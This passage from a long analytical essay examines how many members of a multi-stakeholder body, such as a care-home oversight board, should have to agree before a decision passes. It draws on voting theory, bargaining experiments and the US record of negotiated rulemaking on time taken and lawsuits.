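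The choice of members may also explain some of the agreement. The department picked the negotiators, and under the AHEAD protocols anyone who agreed to serve also accepted the department's facilitator and its rules. On the PSLF committee, the facilitator was from the department. Czulada complained that borrowers had only one seat on that committee and that officials refused a request for a separate civil rights seat. With more critics as members, these committees might have failed to reach consensus more often.

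An agreement can still have value when members accept it because they fear the default. All negotiators compare an offer with what they would get without a deal, and the legal-aid negotiator may well have secured a better rule for students by not blocking this one. But the department had a vote and also controlled the alternative, which it could make worse after hearing everyone's objections. Consensus under these conditions is decent evidence that the department conceded enough to avoid a veto, but much weaker evidence that the participating groups approved of the result.

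A designer who wants agreement to mean more could fix the default before the talks begin. The department could publish the exact rule it will propose if the committee fails, or promise to keep any provision to which nobody has objected. Members could then compare two known texts instead of weighing a proposal against a threat. But members who like the published default will hold out for it, as the member at 9 does in the example, and a promise to keep uncontested provisions reduces the pressure to settle the rest.

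The care-home board has no agency to take over when its members disagree, so its charter needs to state a default for each kind of decision. If members can't agree on staffing reports, for instance, the charter might keep last year's requirements in force or suspend them until members reach a new agreement. The designer should then work out which members would be content with that outcome, since they would have little reason to compromise. The designer should do the same for any procedure for ending deadlock, such as arbitration, because members will compare each proposal with what they expect the arbitrator to decide.

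## Choosing how many must agree

After settling the default, a designer has to decide how many members it takes to change it. The right number depends partly on whether members want different things or disagree about the facts. On the care-home board, the companies may want cheaper staffing while the residents want more generous staffing. Members may also all want to close dangerous homes but disagree about which ones to close because nobody is sure which are dangerous. A high threshold protects members whose interests differ from the majority's, but it protects much less reliably against factual mistakes.

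### Wicksell's case for unanimity

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each public project together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve it only if everyone agreed. In *Knut Wicksell*, Thomas (2023) traces the idea to Wicksell's view that nobody should have to pay more for a public service than it is worth to them.

Suppose the care-home board is considering a regional alarm system that costs £900,000. The system is worth £200,000 to the companies, £500,000 to the residents and £400,000 to the local authorities, so the benefits exceed the cost by £200,000. If each group pays £300,000, the companies lose £100,000 and refuse. But if the companies pay £150,000, the residents £420,000 and the authorities £330,000, all three groups gain. Wicksell argued that the cost of a worthwhile project can always, at least in theory, be divided in a way that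 everyone could accept. If nobody could find such a division, he took that as proof that the project wasn't worth doing.

Majority voting offers no such guarantee. The residents and the authorities could outvote the companies and charge them the whole £900,000 for something worth £200,000 to them.

Wicksell expected unanimity to expand the state, because people would stop opposing useful public services once they knew nobody could overcharge them. But he also worried that a minority could use its veto to obstruct decisions. He later settled for approximate unanimity, which *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, an encyclopedia entry, puts at three-quarters or seven-eighths of the votes. On a nine-member board, that means seven or eight votes.

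His argument is weaker for oversight than for taxes. It relies on members compensating one another, and a company can't decently pay residents to accept a fire risk. It also assumes that a failed vote does no harm, but when one objection keeps a dangerous home open, the residents live with a danger they never agreed to. Rae (1975) went further, arguing that a universal right of consent is impossible because people cannot escape vulnerability to the authority of others.

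### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's compromise into a method for choosing a threshold. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they ask what rule a person would choose before she knows which side of future votes she will be on.

A member choosing how many must agree should expect two kinds of cost. **External costs** are the harm she suffers when other members take decisions she opposes. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group, fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements they never reach. These costs rise as more members have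 to agree. The best rule for her is the one with the lowest total of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision-making costs to climb steeply near unanimity. If one member of a nine-member body demands too much, the others can look for a different seventh vote when seven are enough, but they have no alternative when all nine must agree. In the alarm example, the companies could refuse to pay anything. The residents and the authorities would then pay £900,000 for a system worth exactly £900,000 to them, and the companies would keep the entire gain. Each of the other groups could also hold out for the entire gain, but they can't all get it.

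Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, applies this to zoning. In some American cities, the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules, so a developer needs the consent of the owners of four-fifths. Even a stubborn owner will hesitate to reject reasonable compensation, because he may not find enough neighbours to join his protest. If the developer needed everyone's consent, that owner could demand the whole profit.

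To see how the threshold affects both costs, suppose, as before, that each of nine members independently supports a proposal with probability 0.9.

| Votes required | Chance that the proposal passes | Chance that it passes over one particular member's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 99.2% | 9.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 94.7% | 8.1% |
| 8 of 9 | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 38.7% | 0% |

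If seven of nine members must agree, a proposal has a 95 per cent chance of passing, which is the sum of the chances of exactly nine, eight and seven yes votes (39, 39 and 17 per cent). Raising the threshold from five to seven changes little. Raising it from seven to nine removes an 8 per cent risk of losing a vote but makes more than half of all proposals fail. Proposals do fail this narrowly in practice. A federal committee on areas short of medical care voted 21 to 2 and so failed to reach consensus.

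A member can judge whether the extra protection justifies this drawback without knowing any of these probabilities. Suppose eight members support a proposal and one opposes it. If she is equally likely to be any of the nine, she should want it to pass unless losing would hurt her more than eight times as much as winning would help her. If the vote is seven to two, the threshold is three and a half times. She should therefore want unanimity only for decisions that could do her very serious harm. This leaves out the time and effort spent bargaining, which would make unanimity even less attractive.

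However, if the companies and authorities regularly outvote a residents' representative, she is not equally likely to be on either side, so she has good reason to ask for more protection than this calculation suggests.

Buchanan and Tullock thought a group should use different thresholds for different kinds of decisions. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away their property, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. Legal protections can reduce the harm of losing a vote. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues find that enforceable duties of good faith help explain why lenders and workers can safely leave many decisions to a company's managers.

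Buchanan and Tullock expected members to bargain harder when they differ sharply and know little about one another. A divided multi-stakeholder body therefore has particular difficulty reaching near-unanimity, but its members also have the most to fear from any lower threshold. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that such a group should decide fewer things collectively. A designer could apply this by giving the board a short list of decisions and leaving the rest to the regulator.

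### Why the probabilities are only a starting point

The table assumes that members vote independently, but members of the same group usually don't. Suppose each of the three groups on the care-home board always casts its three votes together and supports a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the other groups. A proposal then passes under unanimity 73 per cent of the time, instead of 39. The rate is the same with a threshold of seven, because any group can still block a proposal, a veto the board's designer may not intend. With a threshold of six, proposals pass 97 per cent of the time, because two groups can pass one without the third.

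Bargaining also violates the assumption. It can win over an objector, but a member who knows this may object to a proposal she would otherwise accept, hoping for a better one. The arithmetic can't show which effect is stronger.

*Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested this with 48 students at Oxford. Each group of three had to divide £20. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked one at random to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Half the students needed two of the three votes to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. They played 15 times, in new groups each time.

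Students passed 87 per cent of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. One reason is that unanimity required a third person to agree, but individual students also became harder to satisfy. In theory, an offer of about 30 per cent of the sum should be just enough to win a player's vote, since a player who refuses it can expect, on average, a third of a sum that is 10 per cent smaller. Students rejected 64 per cent of offers at that level under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. When offers were higher, the voting rule made no detectable difference.

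Miller and Vanberg suggest that a player under majority rule accepts a mediocre offer because the next proposal might leave her out altogether. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals did give one player nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent. The experiment therefore supports both parts of Buchanan and Tullock's argument, because unanimity protected the weakest member and caused more delay.

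Holding out earned the students very little. In the 22 cases where a player voted against a proposal that then failed, the rejected offers averaged 28 per cent of £20, or £5.60, and the next offers averaged 32 per cent of the remaining £18, or £5.76. Holding out therefore raised a player's offer by about 16p on average, while each failed proposal cost the group £2.

### What group size does to agreement

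Miller and Vanberg then ran a larger experiment, with 101 students, to test whether unanimity is worse for big groups. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) compared groups of three and seven. This time the sum halved after every failed round. The table gives the share of first-round proposals that passed.

| | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
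| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Larger groups agreed less often under both rules. The gap between majority rule and unanimity was 14 points in the small groups but only 8 in the large ones, whereas Buchanan and Tullock had expected it to grow with group size.

Large groups reached agreement much more often than they would have if members had voted independently. In a group of three, a proposer needs two other people to agree. If both agreed 74 per cent of the time and voted independently, each accepted about 86 per cent of the time. Six such people would all accept only 41 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 67 per cent. Multiplying probabilities therefore seems to exaggerate how quickly unanimity becomes less likely as a body grows, and the 7 per cent chance of agreement that this method gives a 25-member committee is probably too low.

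These percentages come from only eight laboratory sessions. When Miller and Vanberg allowed for the fact that students in the same session may have influenced one another, the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is fairly weak evidence. The students also bargained over money with strangers, couldn't talk, and had no constituency to answer to. In another experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before each proposal, and they talked for longer under unanimity. Every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end and leave them with less.

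Delay is wasteful by design in both of Miller and Vanberg's experiments. In practice, a group sometimes gains by waiting, and a majority may then settle too early. Suppose three members can share £30 million now or £39 million next year, and each is equally likely to be the one who proposes the division. If they wait, each can expect £13 million on average. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one ally £13 million, keep £17 million and leave the third member with nothing. Neither she nor her ally would gain by waiting, so they settle and the group loses £9 million. Under unanimity, she would have to give each of the others £13 million, leaving her only £4 million, so she prefers to wait.

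The economists Eraslan and Merlo showed in 2002 that majority rule is prone to premature agreement. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) extends their analysis to members who dislike risk. Unanimity still leads to delay wherever majority rule does, and in some other cases, so it can avoid premature agreement only by making members wait more often. An oversight board that expects better safety data in six months might welcome the extra delay, but a board dealing with an outbreak in a care home would not.

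### Fear of the next decision

Members can also block a good proposal because of how it would affect later votes. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) models this for company directors. At each of two dates, the directors choose between the current policy and one alternative, which a strict majority can adopt. Every director benefits from a policy's overall quality and also gets a private benefit from policies of the type she favours.

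For example, this can deadlock a board of three directors, Ann, Beth and Carl. The current policy has a quality of 0. Today's alternative has a quality of 2 and is Ann's favourite type. Tomorrow's alternative will have a quality of only 1 and is equally likely to be Ann's, Beth's or Carl's favourite type. Each director gets 12 extra points whenever the policy in place is their favourite type.

If the board adopts Ann's policy today, Beth gets 2 points today. Tomorrow's alternative will be worse, so Ann and at least one other director will vote to keep Ann's policy, and Beth will get 2 more points, for a total of 4. If the board keeps the current policy, Beth gets nothing today. But everyone will then accept tomorrow's alternative, which brings her 1 point plus a one-in-three chance of 12 more, or 5 points on average. Beth therefore votes no, and Carl does too for the same reason. Ann's policy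 loses by two votes to one, even though all three directors think it is better than the current one.

This deadlock arises under majority rule. Deadlock would be easier under unanimity, because either Beth or Carl could then block the policy alone. With a private benefit of 6 instead of 12, Beth would expect only 3 points from waiting and would vote yes. Donaldson and colleagues find that a diverse board serves shareholders well when directors' biases are small, but that a like-minded majority serves them better when the biases are large. Such a majority doesn't deadlock, although it pursues its own bias at the shareholders' expense.

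Donaldson and colleagues contrast their model with earlier ones in which each voter has a veto and the current policy stays in force unless all agree to change it. In those models, a voter may reject a proposal she likes today because the other side could later veto its replacement. In theirs, directors keep a bad policy because it will be easy to replace.

In their summary for ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute, they advise companies to avoid too much board diversity and to shorten directors' terms. A multi-stakeholder body can't follow the advice on diversity, because it exists to bring different interests together. But it could make new policies expire. If Ann's policy lapsed before tomorrow's vote and left the board at 0 again, Beth would get her 2 points today and keep her chance of 12 tomorrow, so she would vote yes.

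The case for unanimity is stronger when a body can't enforce its decisions. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) examines organisations of sovereign states, where nobody can force an outvoted member to comply. If members value future cooperation enough, they will carry out decisions they voted against, and majority rule can work. If they don't, a majority decision may achieve nothing, and the organisation does better to act only when everyone agrees. A care-home board that can revoke licences doesn't need the companies' consent, but a voluntary industry body whose members can ignore its standards or leave is much closer to the case Maggi and Morelli studied.

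### When members disagree about the facts

The cases so far involve members who know what they want, but members may instead share a goal and be unsure how to reach it. A jury is the usual example, since its members all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that requiring a unanimous guilty verdict can fail to protect the innocent if jurors think about when their votes matter, even though one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

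Their argument also applies to a five-member panel that must vote unanimously to open a care home. Suppose safe and dangerous homes are equally common, and each member does her own inspection, which gives the right answer with probability 0.8. The members consider wrongly opening a home and wrongly refusing one equally bad. They can't discuss their results.

If everyone votes according to her own inspection, a dangerous home opens only when all five inspections are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03 per cent. A safe home opens only when all five are right, which happens 33 per cent of the time, so the panel rejects the other 67 per cent.

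But suppose a member's own inspection went badly. Her vote changes the result only if the other four vote yes. If they are voting honestly, their inspections all went well. Each good inspection quadruples the odds that the home is safe, and each bad one divides them by four. With four good inspections and one bad, the odds are 64 to 1 that the home is safe, so she should vote yes.

Every member with a bad inspection can reason this way. If they all voted yes regardless, though, the others' yes votes would no longer tell her anything. The equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing her behaviour, lies in between. Let *s* be the probability that a member votes yes despite a bad inspection. Each member then votes yes on a safe home with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s*, and on a dangerous home with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. For a member with a bad inspection to be indifferent, four yes votes from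 the others must exactly cancel it out:

((0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*))⁴ = 4

This gives an *s* of about 0.56. Each member now votes yes on a dangerous home with probability 0.64, so the panel opens 11 per cent of such homes, because 0.64 to the fifth power is about 0.11. The same method gives the other results in the table.

| Rule for opening a home | Dangerous homes opened | Safe homes refused |
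|---|---|---|
| Three of five votes | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five votes | 4.4% | 20% |
| All five, voting honestly | 0.03% | 67% |
| All five, voting strategically | 11% | 37% |

Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium because a member's vote matters only when the other four are split evenly, so she should follow her own inspection. If unanimity is required and members vote strategically, the panel opens nearly twice as many dangerous homes as under majority rule and refuses more than six times as many safe ones. Requiring four votes reduces dangerous openings, but the panel then refuses a fifth of safe homes.

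Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that wrongful convictions can become more common as a jury grows. In the care-home example, unanimity lets through 8 per cent of dangerous homes when the body has three members, 11 per cent when it has five and 13 per cent when it has nine. Under majority rule, the share falls from 10 per cent to 6 and then 2, because that rule makes use of the extra inspections.

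The result depends on how cautious the members are. Suppose the five would open a home only if they were at least 90 per cent sure it was safe. Unanimity would then let through 0.5 per cent of dangerous homes and refuse 59 per cent of safe ones, while majority rule would let through 4 per cent and refuse 18 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold means that the members count a dangerous approval as nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and even on that scale majority rule does slightly better overall. A designer who fears dangerous approvals even more than this might still accept unanimity.

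### Talking before the vote

The model's least realistic assumption is that members don't discuss the decision, since oversight boards exist largely for discussion. If the five members honestly shared their inspection results, they could agree to vote unanimously to open the home whenever at least three results were good. Both error rates would then fall to 5.8 per cent.

Coughlan developed this reply in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He added communication among jurors to the model, and the possibility of a mistrial, in which a divided jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. In both versions he identified conditions under which jurors vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. An oversight board could copy the mistrial by ordering fresh inspections after a split vote, so that a single no vote wouldn't decide the outcome.

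Honest discussion is harder when members want different things. Suppose the residents' representative will open a home only if she is 90 per cent sure it is safe, while the company representative needs to be only 50 per cent sure. With three good inspections out of five, the home is 80 per cent likely to be safe, so only he wants to open it. With four, it is over 98 per cent likely to be safe, and both want to open it. If his own inspection went badly but three others went well, he can get the home opened by claiming that his went well too. Members of a multi-stakeholder body often have this sort of conflict, so Coughlan's defence probably applies better to a jury or a panel of independent experts than to such a body.

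The exact threshold can matter less when members talk before they vote. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, found that every threshold short of unanimity then permits the same set of equilibrium outcomes. After talking, members can all vote the same way, and no single member can change the result by voting differently. Under unanimity one member can, so the finding doesn't extend to that rule. It also doesn't show that a real board would reach the same outcome whether it required five votes of nine or seven.

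Laboratory evidence supports part of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave people private clues about which of two states, standing for guilt and innocence, was true. They varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule, and whether members could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, much as the theory predicts.

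The group decisions fitted the theory less well, because unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. This is probably because real people make mistakes, and one person who votes no carelessly, or who ignores the strategic argument, is enough to prevent a unanimous conviction. The five-member example therefore shows how unanimity could fail, but its error rates are not a forecast.

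A unanimous vote may also be a sign that an outside party controls the voters. *When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper on the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, examines judges who may have been captured in this way. Captured judges agree with one another, so a unanimous verdict may come from an honest court facing an easy case or from a captured one. Suppose one care-home board in ten is captured and always votes yes unanimously, while honest boards reach unanimity 39 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of unanimous approvals would then come from captured boards. An approval by eight votes to one could come only from an honest board, because captured members never dissent.

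### Majority rule with a veto

Majority rule makes better use of members' information in these models, and unanimity protects members whom a decision would harm. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proposes a way to get both advantages. Each member can vote yes, vote no or use a veto. A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it.

On the five-member panel, a member who had seen one bad inspection could vote no without deciding the matter alone. Her vote would add her evidence to everyone else's, as under majority rule. A residents' representative who knew that the proposal would harm residents could still veto it. Under ordinary unanimity, every no vote is also a veto, so a member with mild doubts must either block the proposal or hide her doubts.

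Bouton and colleagues' rule depends on members saving the veto for decisions that would really harm them. But a hold-out can still threaten a veto, as she can under unanimity. A board could discourage this by requiring a written reason for each veto or by limiting vetoes to certain subjects. The board would at least know which objections were doubts about the evidence and which were refusals.

### Who speaks under each rule

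Feddersen doubted the supporters' claim that unanimity improves discussion. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, a magazine article about his research, he said that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (Chen 2002). He was concerned with how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk. The strategic model gives some support for this concern, because members who plan to vote yes whatever their own evidence suggests have less reason to share that evidence.

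In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) asked five-person groups to discuss how to redistribute income, varying the number of women and whether the group decided by majority or unanimity. They found a substantial gap between men and women in how much they spoke and how much influence they had. The gap disappeared under unanimity when women were few, and under majority rule when women were many.

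This is good evidence that a decision rule can change a discussion before anyone votes, and that unanimity can help people who are outnumbered. Unanimity didn't help everyone, though, since women in groups with many women did better under majority rule. Also, unlike members of an oversight body, the participants didn't represent organisations. Still, the finding is encouraging for, say, a lone residents' representative on a board of company managers and officials.

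## How consensus rulemaking has performed in the United States

Experiments with students can show how a voting rule changes bargaining, but not whether a government benefits from seeking everyone's agreement. Negotiated rulemaking has a long enough record to test that. Its supporters in Congress mainly promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and both can be measured.

### The rules Coglianese counted

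For his 1997 study, Coglianese searched the Federal Register and ACUS's lists for every negotiated rulemaking that a federal agency had announced since 1983. He found 67. By the end of 1996, agencies had issued final rules in 35 and abandoned 13, and 19 were still pending. The 35 final rules made up 0.07 per cent of the roughly 47,600 that the government issued over the same years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the procedure most, with 12 final rules, three pending and three abandoned.

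"Abandoned" here means that the agency never started the talks, disbanded the committee before it had tried for even a limited agreement, or dropped the regulation altogether, not that the talks deadlocked. Coglianese gave no total for talks that ended without consensus. Some of those talks are counted among the 35 because the agency went on to write the rule itself. For example, one party walked out of the talks on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, and the EPA issued a rule anyway. Kerwin and Langbein's *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) reports that the committee on injecting hazardous waste underground didn't reach final consensus either. Dividing 35 by 67 therefore doesn't give a success rate for consensus, because not all 35 rules came from agreements.

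### How long the rules took

Coglianese measured the time from an agency's announcement that it intended to form a committee to the publication of the final rule. The 35 rules took 835 days on average, with a median of 651. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days, while the farmworker rule took 2,528 days, or nearly seven years.

These figures mean little without a comparison to ordinary rules. The belief that negotiation saved time rested largely on a 1992 study by Kerwin and Furlong. They timed 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules and found that four negotiated ones took 11 months less on average. Coglianese repeated the comparison with all 12 of the agency's finished negotiated rules, then added the three pending ones, counting them as finished at the end of 1996.

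| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's full sample | 1,108 | 872 |
| Their four negotiated rules | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 finished negotiated rules | 1,013 | 777 |
| Those 12 and the three pending rules | 1,129 | 1,104 |

When all 12 negotiated rules are counted, the average time saved falls from 11 months to about three. Even that saving is doubtful, because Coglianese started counting at a later point in the process than Kerwin and Furlong, who used the EPA's internal files. His method gives 647 days for their four negotiated rules instead of 778, probably because agencies do a lot of preparatory work before they announce a committee. When he included rules that were still pending, the saving disappeared.

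The sample is so small that leaving out the farmworker rule lowers the average by four and a half months, to 876 days for the other 11 rules. There's no good reason to leave it out, since the comparison group keeps its slow rules too, but an average this sensitive to one case can't show that negotiation is slower. It does make the claim of large time savings hard to believe. The Education Department, which also uses negotiated rulemaking regularly, reported no significant saving either.

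Negotiated rulemaking also appears to take participants more work, which calendar time does not measure. Preliminary results from Kerwin and Langbein's later research, which Coglianese cites, suggested that participants in negotiations spent about six times as much professional staff time as participants in ordinary rulemakings. A lawyer for an environmental group said he had spent 30 full days on a wood stove rule, and written comments on a draft would have taken him about three.

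### How often the rules ended up in court

Supporters of the 1990 act often told Congress that 80 per cent of the EPA's rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency. Staff who had worked under him confirmed that it was a rough guess, and court records showed much lower rates.

| EPA rules | Share challenged in court |
|---|---|
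| All rules, 1987–1991 | 26% |
| Significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste, 1980–1991 | 35% (77 of 220) |
| Major rules on the same subjects, 1983–1991 | 57% |
| All finished negotiated rules | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Major negotiated rules | 75% (3 of 4) |

Significant rules are those the EPA lists in its twice-yearly regulatory agenda, and major rules are mostly those with an economic effect of more than $100 million a year. The agency doesn't negotiate routine rules, so 35 per cent is the fairest comparison with the 50 per cent for negotiated rules.

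Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had an independent 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about 21 per cent of the time. If negotiation had halved that chance, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. The record is weak evidence that negotiation increases litigation and fairly strong evidence against the big reduction its supporters promised, if the negotiated rules were otherwise typical.

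In five of the six cases, the challengers included groups that had taken part in the talks or had someone on the committee representing their interests. An asbestos industry association signed the statement that concluded the talks on asbestos in schools, then sued unsuccessfully because the EPA had not defined a safe level of exposure. In the sixth case, on wood furniture coatings, three chemical trade associations without seats on the committee objected to its agreed list of chemicals "of potential concern".

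Both members and outsiders challenged the rule on cleaner petrol, although one trade report had called the committee's 1991 agreement nearly litigation-proof. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had been on the committee, and Texaco had gone to court over the EPA's plan to publish data about individual refiners. A unanimous agreement can also leave out people who have a grievance and the means to pursue it. An association of tanker-truck companies, which had no seat on the committee, objected that the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried. Venezuela and Brazil then won a case at the World Trade Organization because the rule discriminated against foreign refiners, and the EPA had to revise it.

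### Harter's objections

Philip Harter, whose 1982 report had led ACUS to recommend negotiated rulemaking, rejected these findings. He criticised how Coglianese measured time, argued that the study ignored differences between lawsuits, and said the results didn't matter much because negotiation produced better rules. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese replied that the first two criticisms disregarded basic standards of empirical research and that Harter had no credible evidence for the third.

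On time, Harter pointed to rules that an agency had already proposed before it turned to negotiation. Counting from the first notice in the Federal Register would make these look very slow. Coglianese had not done this, because his clock started only when the agency announced the negotiation. Harter had a better point about a rule on leaks from chemical equipment, which the EPA delayed after Congress amended the Clean Air Act. Coglianese answered that new laws delay ordinary rules as well. He also tried stopping the clock for that rule when the Federal Register announced the committee's last meeting. The three major negotiated rules on air pollution then averaged 763 days, still longer than the 648 days for the four major air rules in Kerwin and Furlong's sample. (One of those four was itself a negotiated rule, which shows how small these groups are.)

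Coglianese's data give little sign that challenges to negotiated rules were milder than usual, which bears on the objection that a minor lawsuit shouldn't count as much as a serious attack on a rule. These challenges averaged 3.7 petitions each, compared with 3.0 for challenges to EPA rules generally. Judges decided two of the six, close to the usual 29 per cent, and the parties settled or kept talking in most of the others. One decision upheld the rule and the other sent part of it back to the agency, which is also close to the usual pattern.

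Still, these figures don't measure how much was at stake, and at least one of the six lawsuits looks minor. An association of water suppliers challenged a rule on collecting data about drinking water to protect its position before a 45-day deadline, then withdrew after several months of discussions with the EPA. Harter also blamed the dispute over petrol on the underlying statute. He may be right, but unclear statutes affect ordinary rules too, so Coglianese couldn't fairly exclude such lawsuits from only one side of the comparison.

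Harter's claim about quality is the hardest to test, because a rule can be quick to write and free of lawsuits and still be bad. Most of the evidence on it is participants' opinions.

### What participants thought

Kerwin and Langbein interviewed 101 participants in eight EPA negotiations, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They chose people from each of the main interests on every committee, including business, environmental groups and the agency. For comparison, they later interviewed about 50 participants in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein (2000) reported the combined results in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, with funding from the EPA.

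Business, environmental and government participants in negotiations were all more satisfied than their counterparts in ordinary rulemakings, said they had learned more, and thought more highly of the resulting rules. Two-thirds of those who negotiated believed they had substantially affected the outcome. Their higher satisfaction remained after the researchers controlled for how much each person thought the rule benefited her organisation, so it did not come only from getting a favourable rule. Participants also found the EPA about equally responsive under both procedures, which is evidence against the suspicion that negotiation gives interest groups control of the agency.

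The preliminary results that Coglianese cites were more mixed on learning. Negotiators more often said they had learned about technical questions, other participants' positions and how to negotiate, while participants in ordinary rulemakings more often said they had learned about the rule itself, the law and the EPA.

Even satisfied participants had complaints. Freeman and Langbein report that 95 per cent of negotiators named something they disliked, and that smaller, poorer groups found the process particularly burdensome. Organisations spent an average of 26 per cent of their available resources on a negotiation, while environmental groups spent 50 per cent. In the first round of interviews, 35 per cent of the negotiators, all of whom had seats themselves, said that at least one affected interest had no representative.

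The sample probably makes negotiation look better than it was. Kerwin and Langbein dropped the farmworker talks, the slowest case and one of the most bitter, because they couldn't find enough of the participants. Only six of their 101 interviewees came from the one committee in the study that failed to reach consensus. Their findings on quality also rest on interviewees' opinions. Freeman and Langbein acknowledge that the interviews can't show whether negotiated rules are objectively better, and that participants liked the rules partly because they thought the outcomes favoured them.

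### Satisfied participants, unchanged results

Interviews and court records can both be accurate, partly because they cover different people. Kerwin and Langbein asked participants in the negotiations how they felt about the process, so the tanker-truck companies would not have been in the sample, but they could still sue.

Taking part in a process also makes people more inclined to accept it, whether or not they get what they want, according to social psychology research cited by Freeman and Langbein. Members may feel this way when talks end, but the rule must still go through public comment and review by the White House budget office. These stages take as long as they do for any other rule, and the text may change during them. If the final rule departs from the agreement, a member who made concessions to get it may feel cheated as well as disappointed. Coglianese argues that negotiation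 creates disputes that couldn't otherwise arise, about what the committee agreed to and whether the agency kept its word. Members who have spent weeks studying a rule are also better at finding its faults.

A group can appreciate the committee's work and still sue over one clause, because the parties and the EPA usually keep negotiating after a suit is filed. Most significant EPA rules were never challenged in court, so negotiated rulemaking had much less litigation to prevent than Congress believed.

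Negotiators liked the experience more than ordinary participants did, but it also cost them more. In a draft of the second round of interviews, 85 per cent of negotiators and 76 per cent of ordinary participants said that the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Freeman and Langbein conclude that agencies should negotiate more often, because acceptance by the participants matters at least as much as saving time or avoiding lawsuits. This reasoning suits a body whose members can obstruct its decisions, but it is weaker when the people most affected don't take part, since nobody measured their acceptance.

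It is also unclear how much of participants' satisfaction comes from the consensus rule. Coglianese suggests that workshops and round tables could produce the same learning without requiring agreement. Freeman and Langbein doubt that informal discussions would satisfy participants as much. To settle this, researchers would have to compare negotiated rulemaking with equally intensive meetings that didn't aim at consensus, but Kerwin and Langbein compared it only with ordinary rulemaking. Their results support bringing opponents together for long discussions, but don't show that each participant needs a veto.

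### Which rules agencies chose to negotiate

All these comparisons are valid only if the agencies chose fairly typical rules to negotiate. Suppose an agency writes 100 rules. Half are easy and have a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit, and half are hard and have a 60 per cent chance. Overall, 35 per cent will end up in court. If the agency negotiates only easy rules, 10 per cent of those will, and negotiation will appear to have prevented most lawsuits even if it had no effect.

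The legal tests for negotiation favour subjects with few affected interests and a good chance of consensus, which encourages agencies to negotiate easy rules. Coglianese found that the EPA had never negotiated the rules that affected the most organisations, such as its national standards for ozone and fine particles in the air. An internal report recommended the procedure for "second-tier" rules, which put an existing programme into practice. The EPA also gave up on negotiating some hard cases. It considered negotiating a rule on fuel additives but found too little support among the main parties, and it abandoned talks on nitrogen oxide emissions. It issued both rules through the ordinary process, and both were challenged in court.

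Coglianese concludes that if the choice of rules favoured negotiation, its failure to reduce lawsuits is stronger evidence against it than the raw figures alone. He also checked for the opposite bias, that the agency had negotiated an unusually large share of major rules, and found little difference. Four of the 12 negotiated rules (33 per cent) were major, compared with 29 per cent of the significant rules that Kerwin and Furlong had analysed.

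On balance, the way rules were chosen for negotiation probably biases the results in favour of consensus, because talks with the worst prospects were the least likely to start. Kerwin and Langbein's interviews make this a little less certain. When asked why the EPA had chosen a particular rule, participants most often said that the issues were simple or clear, but this accounted for only 12 per cent of the reasons they gave. A high level of conflict made up 9 per cent and a wish to avoid litigation 8 per cent. For the asbestos rule, conflict made up 39 per cent. EPA staff gave 14 different reasons, and nobody described a strict procedure for applying the legal tests. The agency may therefore have chosen some rules because it expected conflict, and a lawsuit over one of those rules is weaker evidence about negotiation.

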